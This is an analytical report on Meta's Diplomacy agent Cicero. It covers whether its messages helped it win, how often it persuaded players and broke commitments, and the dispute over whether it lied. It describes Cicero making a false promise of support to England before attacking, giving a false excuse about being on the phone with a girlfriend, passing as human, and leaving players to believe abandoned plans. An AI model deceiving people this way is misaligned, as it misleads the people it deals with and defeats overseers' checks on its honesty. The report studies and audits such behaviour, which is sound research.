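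Games against six Ciceros are a better test because extra messages had little effect on them. Quadrupling the messages raised the score to only 15.7%, which could be due to chance. Without the intents and filters, the score was 14.5%, almost exactly the score for equal play. The standard error was 1.1 points, so the intents and filters together could still have been worth up to about two points, or a seventh of an average player's score.

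Cicero's score fell more when it could neither send nor read messages. It scored 10.5% against six normal Ciceros, a loss of nearly four points. It may have missed chances to coordinate, or its neighbours may have taken its silence as hostility. Using a value model trained only on human games lowered the score to 8.2%, so good planning mattered at least as much as being able to talk.

The intents may have made so little difference partly because Cicero could coordinate without them. The dialogue model still received the board state and the conversation as input, and it wrote what a strong human player might write. Normally Cicero planned its moves first and wrote messages to fit them. Without intents, it could still propose a move, and if a neighbour accepted, the planner would take the reply into account when choosing Cicero's orders.

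Programs may also tolerate mistakes that people would not. Bakhtin and colleagues expected that human players would ask Cicero to explain its errors or would cooperate with someone else instead. About a quarter of the unfiltered messages in Meta's tests were nonsense, yet removing the filters did not lower Cicero's score against imitation agents. Intents and filters could have mattered more in the league, but Meta reported no league games without them.

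### Real messages against random ones

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the content of messages more directly in 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. The researchers ran 60 games under each of three conditions:

- the three speakers used Cicero's full English;
- only messages that software could translate into game actions got through;
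- the speakers sent random messages from old human games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year.

The random messages looked like Diplomacy talk but had no connection to Cicero's plans. If the content of its messages helped Cicero win, the speakers should have done worse with random messages.

The researchers estimated how the type of message and the choice of power affected a player's final number of supply centres. Move-related messages did best, adding 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), but neither they nor full English messages differed significantly from random ones. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6).

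This is the best evidence that the content of Cicero's messages contributed little to its strength against other Ciceros, but it does not rule out a useful effect. An average player holds 4.9 of the 34 centres, so a gain of 0.9 would be an increase of 18%. The design could also hide some benefits, because if one speaker persuaded another to make a bad move, the first's gain would offset the second's loss in the average. The random-message games also differ from games in which a player is silent, so the result is compatible with the four-point loss in Meta's simulations.

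Other agents have gained far more from negotiation. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let Diplomacy agents propose contracts to each other in a formal notation. One type specified both players' complete actions for the next turn, much like the current-turn part of a Cicero intent. All the agents chose their moves with the same policy and algorithm, so only the ability to negotiate differed. Over 10,000 games, agents that could agree on these contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. A looser contract that only ruled out attacks, used with a simpler procedure, raised the win rate by 56%.

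Exchanging plans can therefore be very valuable in Diplomacy. But these contracts were exact and binding, whereas Cicero had to describe its plan in English to a player who might doubt it, and either could later change plans. Much of the value of a shared plan may depend on whether the recipient can rely on it.

### How often Cicero changed people's plans

To find out whether a message changed a player's move, researchers need to know what the player planned to do beforehand. In their 24 games between people and Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues used the moves that each human player had entered before negotiating, and Cicero's logged intents.

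A suggestion counted as successful if the suggested order was absent from the recipient's initial plan but present in the final orders. Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden instead, and the fleet goes to Sweden. England's suggestion counts as a success, but it would not if Germany had planned to go to Sweden all along.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded |
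|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. That rate implies about 560 suggestions from Cicero to people, of which about 60 succeeded, and about 180 suggestions between people, of which about 40 succeeded. The difference in success rates is too large for chance alone to explain if each suggestion is treated as independent.

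Weaker messages may not be the whole explanation. The players knew that some of their opponents were programs and may have trusted them less. Cicero's planner also favoured proposals that the recipient was already fairly likely to follow, and a proposal that matches the recipient's existing plan cannot count as persuasion. It can still be useful, because both players then know which move to support.

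The software that detected persuasion made mistakes. In a check of about 4,800 messages, 81% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 72% of all real cases. A recipient could also adopt a suggested move for an unrelated reason, such as a better offer from someone else. The persuasion percentages are therefore more useful for comparing groups than as exact measures of influence.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games even though it persuaded people about half as often as they persuaded each other, so its success evidently did not depend on being unusually persuasive.

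Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, tested Cicero's moves and messages separately by using it as an adviser in 12 games. Each turn, they randomly assigned each human player to see suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players gained the most supply centres when they saw both. Move advice alone was associated with a small gain, and message advice alone with worse results.

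Players used few of the suggested messages. Novices accepted 6.3% of the messages and 32.6% of the suggested moves, while experienced players accepted 3.4% and 6.4%. But many of the messages players wrote themselves were close to the suggestions, and reading the advice may have helped on its own. The effects were small, but they suggest that Cicero's messages were most useful to someone who could also see good moves to go with them.

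### Readability and winning are separate

In this report, a message is readable if an observer can connect it to the plan behind it, but whether it helps the sender win depends on how the recipient responds. In simulated games against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents did as well as the full version, although its messages no longer came from a recorded plan. A developer who looked only at these scores would have seen no reason to keep the intents, but also no sign that they hurt performance.

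Close agreement between messages and strategy did not guarantee better results for later language models either. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) had several models play Diplomacy with and without negotiation, and a judge model found that at least 98% of each model's messages matched its stated strategy. In the four-agent games, OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it, DeepSeek-R1 finished with 16 in both cases, and GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17 with negotiation. These appear to be totals from single games, so the individual changes may be due to chance.

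Experiments with newer bargaining agents also give mixed results. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared agents that could see the other side's written messages with agents that could not. Seeing the messages barely changed how accurately the agents judged their counterpart and did not increase what they earned. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a much larger effect for one seller trained by reinforcement learning. Without text, its rate of completed deals fell from 63% to 2.5% in one setting and from 76% to 30% in another. The deals it still made strongly favoured the seller, so text seems to have mattered more for reaching a deal than for getting a good price. The seller had learned to bargain with text, which may explain part of the drop.

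A comparable test of Cicero would have to keep the filters and the number of messages the same and change only the source of the intents. One version could use the planner's intents and the other those of the imitation intent model, which predicts what a person would propose. The intents in both versions would be equally easy to read, and games against people would show whether better plans made the messages more effective.

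## Whether Cicero did what it said

Intents made no clear difference to Cicero's scores in simulated games, but Meta also used them to keep the agent's messages honest. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that conditioning messages on the action Cicero planned to play "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". Critics later found league games in which Cicero promised a player support and then attacked. Whether such cases count against the design depends on how each promise failed, because intents guard against only some of the ways a message can mislead a player.

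### Four ways to mislead another player

In these invented examples, Cicero plays France and writes to England.

| Case | Example | Can intent grounding prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting message | Cicero plans to attack Belgium but tells England it will support the English move there | Often, but not always |
| Changed plan | Cicero plans to support England and says so, then attacks after a better offer from Germany | No |
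| Withholding | Cicero plans to attack Belgium and asks England only about Norway | No |
| Uncovered statement | Cicero says it replied late because of a family dinner | No |

Intent grounding ties each message to Cicero's plan at the time, so it can reduce only messages that conflict with that plan. It does not prevent all of them, because the dialogue model sometimes produced messages that did not match the intent, and the intent-correspondence filter missed about a third of the mismatches in Meta's own check.

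Preventing changed plans would require a planner that gave weight to consistency with its earlier messages, and Cicero's gave this very little. Withholding information was partly deliberate, since the value filter removed many of the draft messages that revealed an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce that they are about to play rock.

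Uncovered statements are about things an intent does not contain. They include claims about Cicero's life outside the game, reasons for a move, and promises about anything beyond the next turn or two. A promise of peace for the whole game is mostly uncovered, because the planner had chosen orders only for the current turn.

Conflicting messages and changed plans can both result in a broken commitment, where a player says it will give an order and then does not. An observer who sees only the messages and the final orders cannot tell which of the two caused it. Withholding information breaks no promise, so a count of broken commitments misses it.

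### Counting broken commitments in 24 games

The best available count of how often Cicero did what it said comes from 24 games between people and Cicero that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran for their 2024 study. People filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league, and the players knew that some of their opponents were programs. People and Cicero sent 27,665 messages in total.

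To compare this many messages with the players' orders, the researchers trained a parser, a program that turns a sentence into a structured description of who does what. The descriptions use a notation called abstract meaning representation. On Diplomacy messages, a standard parser scored only 22.8 out of 100 for agreement with human annotators. Training on annotated Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9. Most of the further rise to 66.6 came from giving the parser each message's sender and recipient and replacing pronouns with country names.

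In the study's main illustration, England suggests that Germany move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, and Germany agrees. The parser turns this agreement into the order F SKA - SWE. The software then looks for that order among Germany's final orders. If the fleet attacks England in Norway instead, Germany has broken a commitment:

BC = 1 if the promised order is missing from the sender's final orders, and 0 otherwise

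| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, about half the rate for people messaging each other. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if messages were independent, but messages from the same game are not.

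Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector had flagged 39 messages, 20 of them correctly. About half of its alarms were therefore false (precision 0.51), and it missed more than a quarter of the broken commitments (recall 0.71).

False alarms matter more for Cicero than for people because its detected rate is lower. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the messages that contained no broken commitment. If that rate held for every group, about 28 of Cicero's 53 cases with people would be false alarms, as would about nine of the 35 cases between people. Correcting for both false alarms and missed cases gives rates of broken commitments of roughly 0.5% for Cicero and 1.6% for people. The true gap could be wider than published, but the false-alarm rate probably varies with how much a player writes about moves.

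Some errors came from the parser. When Italy told Turkey "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged", the parser interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia. Others came from the definition, which covers only specific moves, not promises of friendship. In one game, the human playing Germany agreed with France that both would keep their armies out of the border regions, then planned to move into the Ruhr. The detector missed this because the two had reached the agreement over a long conversation, and the software checked only one message back.

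### Why a rate per message is not a rate per promise

Counting broken promises per message can make a player look more honest just for sending more messages. If two players each break one of their ten promises, but the first sends 100 messages and the second sends 200, their rates are 1% and 0.5%.

Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in these games, and people sent about 107. Dividing the detected cases by seats instead of messages gives nearly equal rates of 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person. However, this comparison is biased against Cicero, because a player who sends twice as many messages also gets about twice as many false alarms. With the same correction as before, the figures are about 0.7 for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

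Wongkamjan and colleagues did not report how many promises each side made in total, so the share that each side kept can't be calculated. People and Cicero suggested moves to others in a similar share of their messages, so they may also have talked about their own moves at similar rates. If so, Cicero kept its specific promises more often than people did. But this evidence is indirect, because it comes from suggestions about the recipient's orders rather than promises about the sender's own.

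### Lies or changes of plan?

The detector compares messages with final orders, so its count includes both messages that conflicted with the sender's plan when sent and messages whose sender changed plans afterward. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception even if the sender meant no harm, because the recipient may act on the old promise. For example, England might waste a support order on a German fleet that has gone elsewhere.

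The human players marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, which gives some evidence about which case was more common for them. Experts labelled 16 messages in a sample of 1,611 as deceptive, and the senders had not marked 13 of those 16 as lies. One player, as England, told Germany "Yeah I am holding London" and marked the message as true, but then moved the army in London to Edinburgh. Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and some players may not have admitted to lying. Still, when players broke promises, it often seems to have been because they changed their minds.

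The reverse pattern was even stronger. Players had marked 75 messages in the sample as lies, and the experts agreed with them on only three. Many human lies were about alliances and attitudes, so there was no order to contradict them.

Cicero could not mark its own messages, but its intents could have served the same purpose. The researchers logged 2,632 intents for the 20,270 messages Cicero sent, and used these intents as a record of what it planned before each round of talks. The record was enough to study persuasion, but it does not show the plan behind each message.

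Meta's tests also do not show whether Cicero's broken commitments came from messages that conflicted with its intents or from changed plans. If the intent-correspondence filter worked as well in play as in Meta's check, about 0.9% of Cicero's messages would still have conflicted with their intents, which is close to the 0.76% of messages to people in which the detector found a broken commitment. Conflicting messages could therefore account for most of the broken commitments. But many of the conflicts in Meta's check may not have been promises, so changed plans could account for most of the broken commitments instead.

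### Why people thought Cicero lied more

The human players had the opposite impression of who was honest. They judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them (1,005) to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people (162). Both percentages are far higher than the rates of broken commitments.

People who suspected a lie were rarely right about specific promises. Experts reviewed 1,868 messages that people had received, including 289 that the recipients thought were lies. The experts considered only five of those 289 deceptive, and found seven more deceptive messages that the recipients had believed. Some recipients may have been reacting to false friendliness, which the experts' labels would not capture well.

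Knowing that some opponents were programs probably made people more suspicious. Players guessed which powers Cicero controlled, and the average F-score of their guesses rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. The F-score combines precision and recall, and is 1 for perfect guesses. A player who has identified France as a program may distrust everything France writes.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. The study reports 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to other people, or 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. Because people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other, it is fairer to compare the share of lies among the messages each received, which was about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people. The researchers suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges.

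Cicero's faults may have added to the distrust. A player who sees it reverse a suggestion without explanation, as it did over Venice in Meta's test game, could easily take the mistake for a trick. Bland messages from a neighbour that then attacks may look dishonest in hindsight. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the programs.

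### What Meta claimed and what its critics found

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue through its planner to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Meta AI and the Diplomacy expert Andrew Goff went further. Meta AI's page about the agent presents honesty as part of Cicero's strength as a player. In the team's Reddit Q&A, posted through the account MetaAI_Official, Goff agreed with a colleague that Cicero had "lied" only by accident.

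After searching the transcripts of Cicero's games, Park and colleagues disputed in 2023 that the agent did what it said. The 2023 version of their paper, which they revised in 2024, called Cicero "an expert liar". They also quote Mike Lewis of the Cicero team as saying that the agent would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They argued that an honest player must mean a commitment when making it and must then keep it, and that Cicero had failed to do either.

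Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Meta's team called a message honest if it matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it. Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet their definition without having beliefs or intentions, as long as it shows a pattern of behaviour that misleads people and that a goal other than truth explains well. If Cicero repeatedly changed its plans after sending messages, those messages could be honest by Meta's standard and deceptive by theirs. In the 2024 version, Park and colleagues add that "systematic" is subjective and that they use their definition more as a guide than as a strict standard.

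The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, published a response to Park and colleagues' article from Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham. He called the concerns serious but asked whether the AI systems in the article had acted intentionally. That question is hard even to pose for most of the article's examples, but for Cicero it has a fairly concrete version, which is whether a message agreed with the specific action the planner had for Cicero at that moment.

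Park and colleagues' examples can show that Cicero misled people, but not how often, because they chose the examples from the transcripts and did not count the promises Cicero kept. Their two main examples come from a single league game, number 438141, in which Cicero played France and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. They write that repeated deception helped Cicero win. This is plausible, but nobody has replayed the game without the false promises, and Cicero usually did well anyway.

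### The promise to England

The most serious charge is that Cicero planned a deception. In the 2024 version of the example, Cicero agreed with Germany to a "Sealion", a joint attack on England. It then told England that it would support the English fleet's move from the North Sea to Belgium. Once England seemed convinced, Cicero told Germany. At the end of the turn, it attacked England in Belgium instead of supporting it.

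The 2023 version instead described the promise as an offer to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. That kind of promise is harder to check because it depends on what other players do. The revision makes the case stronger by naming a specific promise and the order that broke it.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain the example, because Cicero made its offer to England only after planning the attack with Germany. That order is suspicious, but it does not prove their point, because the planner ran again after every message and an agreement with Germany did little to constrain its later plans. Cicero could have switched from attacking England to supporting it and then back again, which is consistent with Lewis's remark that it sometimes changes its mind.

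*We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the same explanation for the 2023 version of the example. It concedes that Cicero's plan could have changed between every pair of messages, so that each message was honest when sent, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. It judges deception by whether Cicero's words and actions together looked deceptive and harmed another player. The post also points to a message in which Cicero told Germany that England thought it had French support. That message suggests that Cicero no longer planned to help England by then, but it does not show what Cicero planned when it made the earlier promise.

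A conflicting message is at least as plausible as a double change of plan, and Cicero's design suggests how it could have sent one. The planner picked the recipient's half of an intent to suit Cicero's own planned action. If Cicero was planning to attack with Germany, it would have helped for an English fleet to leave the North Sea, so the intent could have combined a French attack with an English move to Belgium.

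The dialogue model's training data contained few honest messages paired with hostile plans. Given a hostile intent, the model might have written an offer of support, as people usually do when they want a neighbour to move. The value filter would probably have kept the offer, because it made England more likely to go where Cicero wanted. The intent-correspondence filter should have rejected it, but that filter was weakest for surprise attacks.

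If this is what happened, Goff's description of Cicero's lies as accidents is only partly right. No component would have chosen to make a false promise, and the promise would have been an error by the dialogue model. But the planner would have picked the English move because it left England exposed, and the filters would have let the false promise through partly because it worked. It is impossible to tell from the published transcript whether this happened.

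The intent behind the offer would separate the possibilities:

| Cicero's planned action when it made the offer | Case |
|---|---|
| Support the English fleet's move to Belgium | Changed plan |
| Attack Belgium | Conflicting message |
| Use the relevant unit for something else | Conflicting message, followed by a change of plan |

In any case, Cicero also did not tell England about its arrangement with Germany. That is normal in Diplomacy, where private conversations exist so that players can make secret agreements, and Meta never claimed that Cicero would reveal them.

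### The other examples

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, which neither side would enter, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues call this a betrayal but do not claim that Cicero planned it from the start. The natural reading is that the plan changed, because the planner could have chosen peace when Cicero made the agreement and an attack a few messages later. But ruling out a conflict between Cicero's messages to England and its intent at the time would require seeing that intent.

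In a third example, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with Russia. Cicero later attacked, and the human playing Russia asked why. Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then attack Austria.

The attack probably reflects a changed plan. If the agreement was supposed to last several turns, most of it was also uncovered, because no planned action corresponded to the later part.

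Cicero's explanation is a separate statement that its planned intent did not cover. The planner did compute the chance of a Russian attack, so the stated reason could happen to be correct, but the dialogue model wrote it without access to that calculation. Park and colleagues give the answer too much weight as evidence by treating it as Cicero explaining its deception.

In the best-known example, which did not involve moves, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero returned, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, posted the exchange on social media.

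This statement is plainly false, and the intent does not cover it. An intent contains only orders, so the dialogue model could have followed it perfectly and still falsely claimed to have a girlfriend. Meta's list of blocked words and phrases was meant to stop such claims, but it evidently did not block this reply.

The excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, as Park and colleagues suggest, but the planner did not choose it for that purpose. Meta's experiment also contributed to the false impression that Cicero was a person. The team did not tell players which opponent was a program, partly to see whether Cicero could pass as human and partly because they expected people to treat a known program differently. They told all the participants afterwards and asked for permission before publishing their conversations.

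### Telling people about a change of plan

*We need to talk about Cicero* compares Cicero's changes of plan to those of someone who agrees to share a flat and is then offered a job in another town. Withdrawing is forgivable if they tell their prospective flatmate straight away, but much less so if they say nothing for weeks. On this view, someone who honestly changes their plan has a duty to warn those who relied on the old one.

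Nothing in Cicero's published design ensured that it would warn a player when it changed a plan it had told them about. The model that timed its messages did not take its intents as input, so a change of plan did not by itself trigger a message. The planner also kept no list of outstanding promises. If the dialogue model drafted a warning such as "I can't support you after all", the value filter might well have dropped it, because the warning would help England defend itself.

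Cicero could therefore end up withholding information when its plan changed. Its promise to England was honest when made, but once the planner switched to an attack, Cicero let England go on believing something false. Intent grounding could not prevent this because it checks only new messages against the current plan. A fix would have needed another component to compare each new plan with earlier promises and either penalise the change or send a correction. Either would probably have lost Cicero some points.

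### What would settle the disputed cases

The decisive evidence about the promise to England is the intent that the dialogue model received for that message. The final orders show the attack, but not whether Cicero changed its plan or never meant to help. An intent from elsewhere in the system might differ, because the processes for different conversations could briefly work from different plans.

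Park and colleagues worked from game transcripts and public sources, and they cited no logged intents. Meta released files of league games with its code, but included only the conversations of players who gave permission. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists that repository as archived and last updated in April 2023. Bakhtin and colleagues published a separate archive of the data behind their paper's figures and tables. To settle an example, a reader would need the intent attached to that exact message, because the text, the time and the orders that followed would not be enough.

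Researchers could also rerun the planner on the same position and conversations. Because the planner samples its candidate actions at random, they would need many runs, and these would give the probability of each plan instead of the original plan. If the planner chose to support England in 60 of 100 reruns of the moment just before the promise, a changed plan would be a reasonable explanation. If it never did, the message almost certainly conflicted with the plan. But the planner took all of Cicero's conversations as input, so a rerun could be wrong if even one player had refused permission to publish theirs.

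New games would give clearer evidence. Wongkamjan and colleagues already had the agent, the human players and a working detector, so they would only have needed to save the intent behind every message. They could then have checked whether each broken commitment came from a message that conflicted with Cicero's intent at the time or from a later change of plan. The detector flagged 53 cases between Cicero and people, about half of them false alarms, so a Diplomacy expert could have checked them all by hand.

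## What the planner's records show and what they leave out

The intent behind Cicero's promise to England would show whether Cicero meant to keep it. An observer could learn more from Cicero's internal records, because the planner also produced predictions and scores that it never passed to the dialogue model.

For each message, full logs could contain:

- Cicero's intended action, and the action it hoped the recipient would take;
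- the probability of each action on the other players' shortlists;
- Cicero's expected score for each action the recipient might take;
- the expected score and anchor probability of each action Cicero considered for itself;
- the rejected drafts and the results of each filter.

A researcher with Cicero's model files could collect these records from new games. Meta's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, include a command that runs one Cicero against six imitation agents.

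### Auditing one message

In one negotiation, Cicero plays France and tries to end its fight with England. England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Suppose Cicero replies, "Deal, I'm heading back to the North Atlantic." The planned moves and the 85% in the table come from Bakhtin and colleagues. The reply and the other numbers are invented.

| Record | Entry | What an observer learns |
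|---|---|---|
| Cicero's half of the intent | Its fleet returns to the North Atlantic | The reply matches the plan |
| England's half of the intent | F ENG - NTH | Cicero hopes England will leave the Channel |
| Prediction for England | 85% leaves, 15% attacks | Cicero also expects England to leave |
| Cicero's score for each English action | 0.19 if England leaves, 0.11 if it attacks | Cicero has a lot to lose if England breaks the deal |
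| Scores of Cicero's own options | 0.178 for withdrawing, 0.182 for attacking Edinburgh | Breaking the deal would score slightly better |
| Anchor probabilities of those options | 60% for withdrawing, 5% for attacking | A person would probably withdraw after this conversation |

The reply is honest in Meta's sense, but the last two rows show that the promise is fragile. An attack would score 0.004 more than a withdrawal. Cicero still withdraws because the planner's small bonus for human-like actions is larger for withdrawing, by 0.003 × log(60/5), or about 0.0075. If the attack's score rose by another 0.004, Cicero would break the promise. An observer could therefore use these rows to spot a promise at risk before the players revealed their orders, but could not do so from the intent alone.

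The value filter's records come closest to showing what the message was for, because they include each draft's estimated effect on the recipient's moves. If a draft accepting the deal raised the chance of an English withdrawal from 85% to 91%, while a vague draft left it at 85%, the observer could see what the acceptance was expected to achieve. But with a withdrawal worth 0.08 points, the drafts would differ by only about 0.005, which is too little to trigger the filter, so this effect would not be the reason Cicero chose the draft.

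### Scores without reasons

The audit shows that Cicero scored one action higher than another, but not why it rated the resulting position higher. The scores came from the value model, a neural network that outputs only numbers. A score of 0.19 might reflect a safe coast, a weak neighbour or some pattern that players have no name for.

An observer also could not follow the reasoning through a sequence of moves. A chess program can often print the moves it expects to come next, but Cicero's planner simulated only the current turn and then used the value model to evaluate the result. Any foresight beyond that turn was inside the network. The later orders in an intent don't show this foresight, because the planner did not choose them.

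An observer could move a unit on the board and see how the score changed. This would be an experiment on a trained network, similar to those researchers run on systems that nobody designed to be readable.

### Why Cicero wrote or stayed silent

The message scheduler, the model that determined whether Cicero wrote to a player, received neither the intent nor the text of the next message as input. It was trained on the timing of messages in human games, but the *Supplementary Materials* explain that the data from those games lacked the start and end times of turns, so the scheduler often picked times too close to the deadline or past it. During play, Meta therefore used only the scheduler's prediction of whether to send a message at all.

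Cicero left a message unanswered only if the scheduler estimated the chance of no further message at 75% or more. Meta chose this cut-off using 59 situations in which annotators had judged whether a message deserved a reply. The scheduler matched their judgments 92% of the time, but this figure is probably somewhat too high because it comes from the same cases Meta used to choose the cut-off.

Suppose Cicero is about to attack Germany and does not answer Germany's question about Burgundy. The log might record an 82% chance of no further message, meaning that people in similar conversations usually stop writing. This would not show that Cicero was hiding the attack, which was not an input to the scheduler. If the scheduler had allowed a reply and the filters had rejected the drafts, the plan could have caused the silence. Full logs would distinguish these cases, but an observer with only the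 intent could not.

In the first two game years, a rule made Cicero try to contact every player at the start of each turn, whatever its plans. Meta added this rule, and the one triggered by planned cooperation, partly because a scheduler that copied typical behaviour would have sent too few messages. The top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player.

### Talk that the plan did not cover

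In a test game, Cicero played Austria and one of the researchers played Italy. The researcher asked whether to attack Turkey or head west. Cicero replied that Turkey's move to Armenia was "really great" and recommended a "lepanto", Diplomacy players' name for an Italian attack on Turkey by sea, because Turkey had committed so heavily against Russia.

The intent could account for only a small part of this advice. It might have included the Italian fleet's first moves towards Turkey, but not Turkey's earlier move, the enthusiasm or the reason for attacking. The dialogue model could have taken Turkey's move from the order history, and an observer could check that claim against the public record. The reason is harder to check, even though one of Cicero's 16 nonsense classifiers was meant to catch bad justifications. That classifier was trained to distinguish human explanations from machine-written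 ones, so it could reject an implausible reason but couldn't detect when a plausible one had nothing to do with the planner's choice.

Statements about what a third player will do are hard to trace to the planner. The planner predicted the moves of all six opponents, so the logs would contain a forecast for Turkey, but the dialogue model did not receive that forecast when writing to Italy. If Cicero told Italy that Turkey would attack Russia, the observer could check whether the planner had predicted the attack, but a match would not show that the forecast had produced the statement. Nothing in the planner corresponded to claims about feelings or a life outside the game, such as Cicero's excuse about its girlfriend.

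Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that control over Cicero's questions was limited, and the limits extended beyond wording. A question is useful because of its answer, but the value filter estimated only how the recipient would act after reading the draft. It did not simulate a reply, so it could not estimate what Cicero might learn.

The researchers present the conversation with Italy as Cicero "building an alliance through discussion of a longer-term strategy". The messages do read that way, but Cicero did not model long-term relationships, and its planner had no record of an alliance. Any lasting agreement existed only in the conversation, which was part of the input to Cicero's models when they planned moves and wrote messages. That input was limited to 2,048 tokens, including the board and recent orders, so it could eventually exclude the messages that founded an alliance.

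### Concept bottlenecks and the way around them

Image recognition researchers have tried a stricter way to make a system readable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-named concepts, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* to grade knee arthritis from X-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. If the model mistakes a smudge for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that prediction and see how the grade changes.

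The restriction did not make the X-ray grades less accurate. On a harder task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

Even a strict bottleneck can carry hidden information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the probabilities that a handwritten digit was a 4 and that it was a 5. A second network then tried to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two numbers. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the correct answer was always "no" for both and couldn't help separate odd from even. The second network was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

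It could do this because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. Some digits look slightly more like a 4 than others do, and these small differences carry information about the digit's shape. This is called leakage. Someone who took the concept names literally would misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

Cicero's intents were less prone to this kind of leakage. The dialogue model received definite orders without probabilities, and Meta did not train the planner and the dialogue model together, so nothing pushed them toward using the choice of orders as a code. Some risk remains in principle, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no concepts can carry more information than their names suggest.

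The larger problem was that the dialogue model also saw the board and the whole conversation, so this information could shape a message without passing through the intent. Koh and colleagues call such a route a side channel. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) treats systems that predict from named concepts plus other information as a separate class, and Cicero's dialogue model had the same structure.

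For example, the dialogue model could have promised England to go to the North Atlantic without using the intent, because England had just mentioned it before the audited reply. An observer could test this by replacing the planned withdrawal with an attack on Edinburgh and recalculating the probability of the words "North Atlantic". A fall from 90% to 20% would show that the intent strongly influenced the reply. If the probability stayed near 90%, Cicero would probably have made the same promise while planning to attack.

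Named concepts can remain useful even when a model has a side channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes bird classifiers trained with only 22 attributes, too few to identify the species reliably. A model restricted to those attributes was right 47.6% of the time, while one that also had 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%. The second model still improved when someone corrected its attributes, because its training had penalised wrong answers when the correct attributes were supplied. Corrections had little effect on similar models trained without that penalty.

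Meta's training was similar in that the dialogue model always received the labelled intent while learning to predict a message. This may help explain why its messages changed when the researchers swapped the intent. But the evidence from bird photographs may not apply to conversation, where earlier messages often make the next one easy to guess.

Developers can also weaken the side channel by switching it off at random during training, as described in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), so that the model learns to rely on the concepts when it can. For Cicero, this would have meant sometimes hiding the board and the conversation from the dialogue model. Hiding them permanently would have created a true bottleneck, but Cicero could not have answered a question it had not seen. Other generative systems face the same trade-off. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*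 (2026) explains that some of them keep an unnamed channel because no fixed list of concepts can capture everything in the input.

### Faithfulness, completeness and intelligibility

A recorded intent is faithful if it influenced the message. Cicero's intents mostly meet this standard for messages about the current turn's moves. Cicero chose the intent before writing the message, and experts found that adding the intent made drafts more consistent with the plan. But its influence on any one message remains uncertain until someone substitutes a different intent and checks whether the message changes.

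A record is complete if it accounts for everything in the message. Espinosa Zarlenga gives a formal version of this standard for concept-based models:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

For Cicero, Y would be the message, X the board and the conversation, and C the intent. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. The formula means that once you know the intent, you can learn almost nothing more about the message from the board and the conversation. Cicero clearly fails this test, since the reasons it gave, its tone and most of its remarks about other players had to come from outside the intent. Full logs would supply some of what the intent leaves out. With every input and random choice saved, a researcher could even regenerate the message word for word, but that wouldn't explain it.

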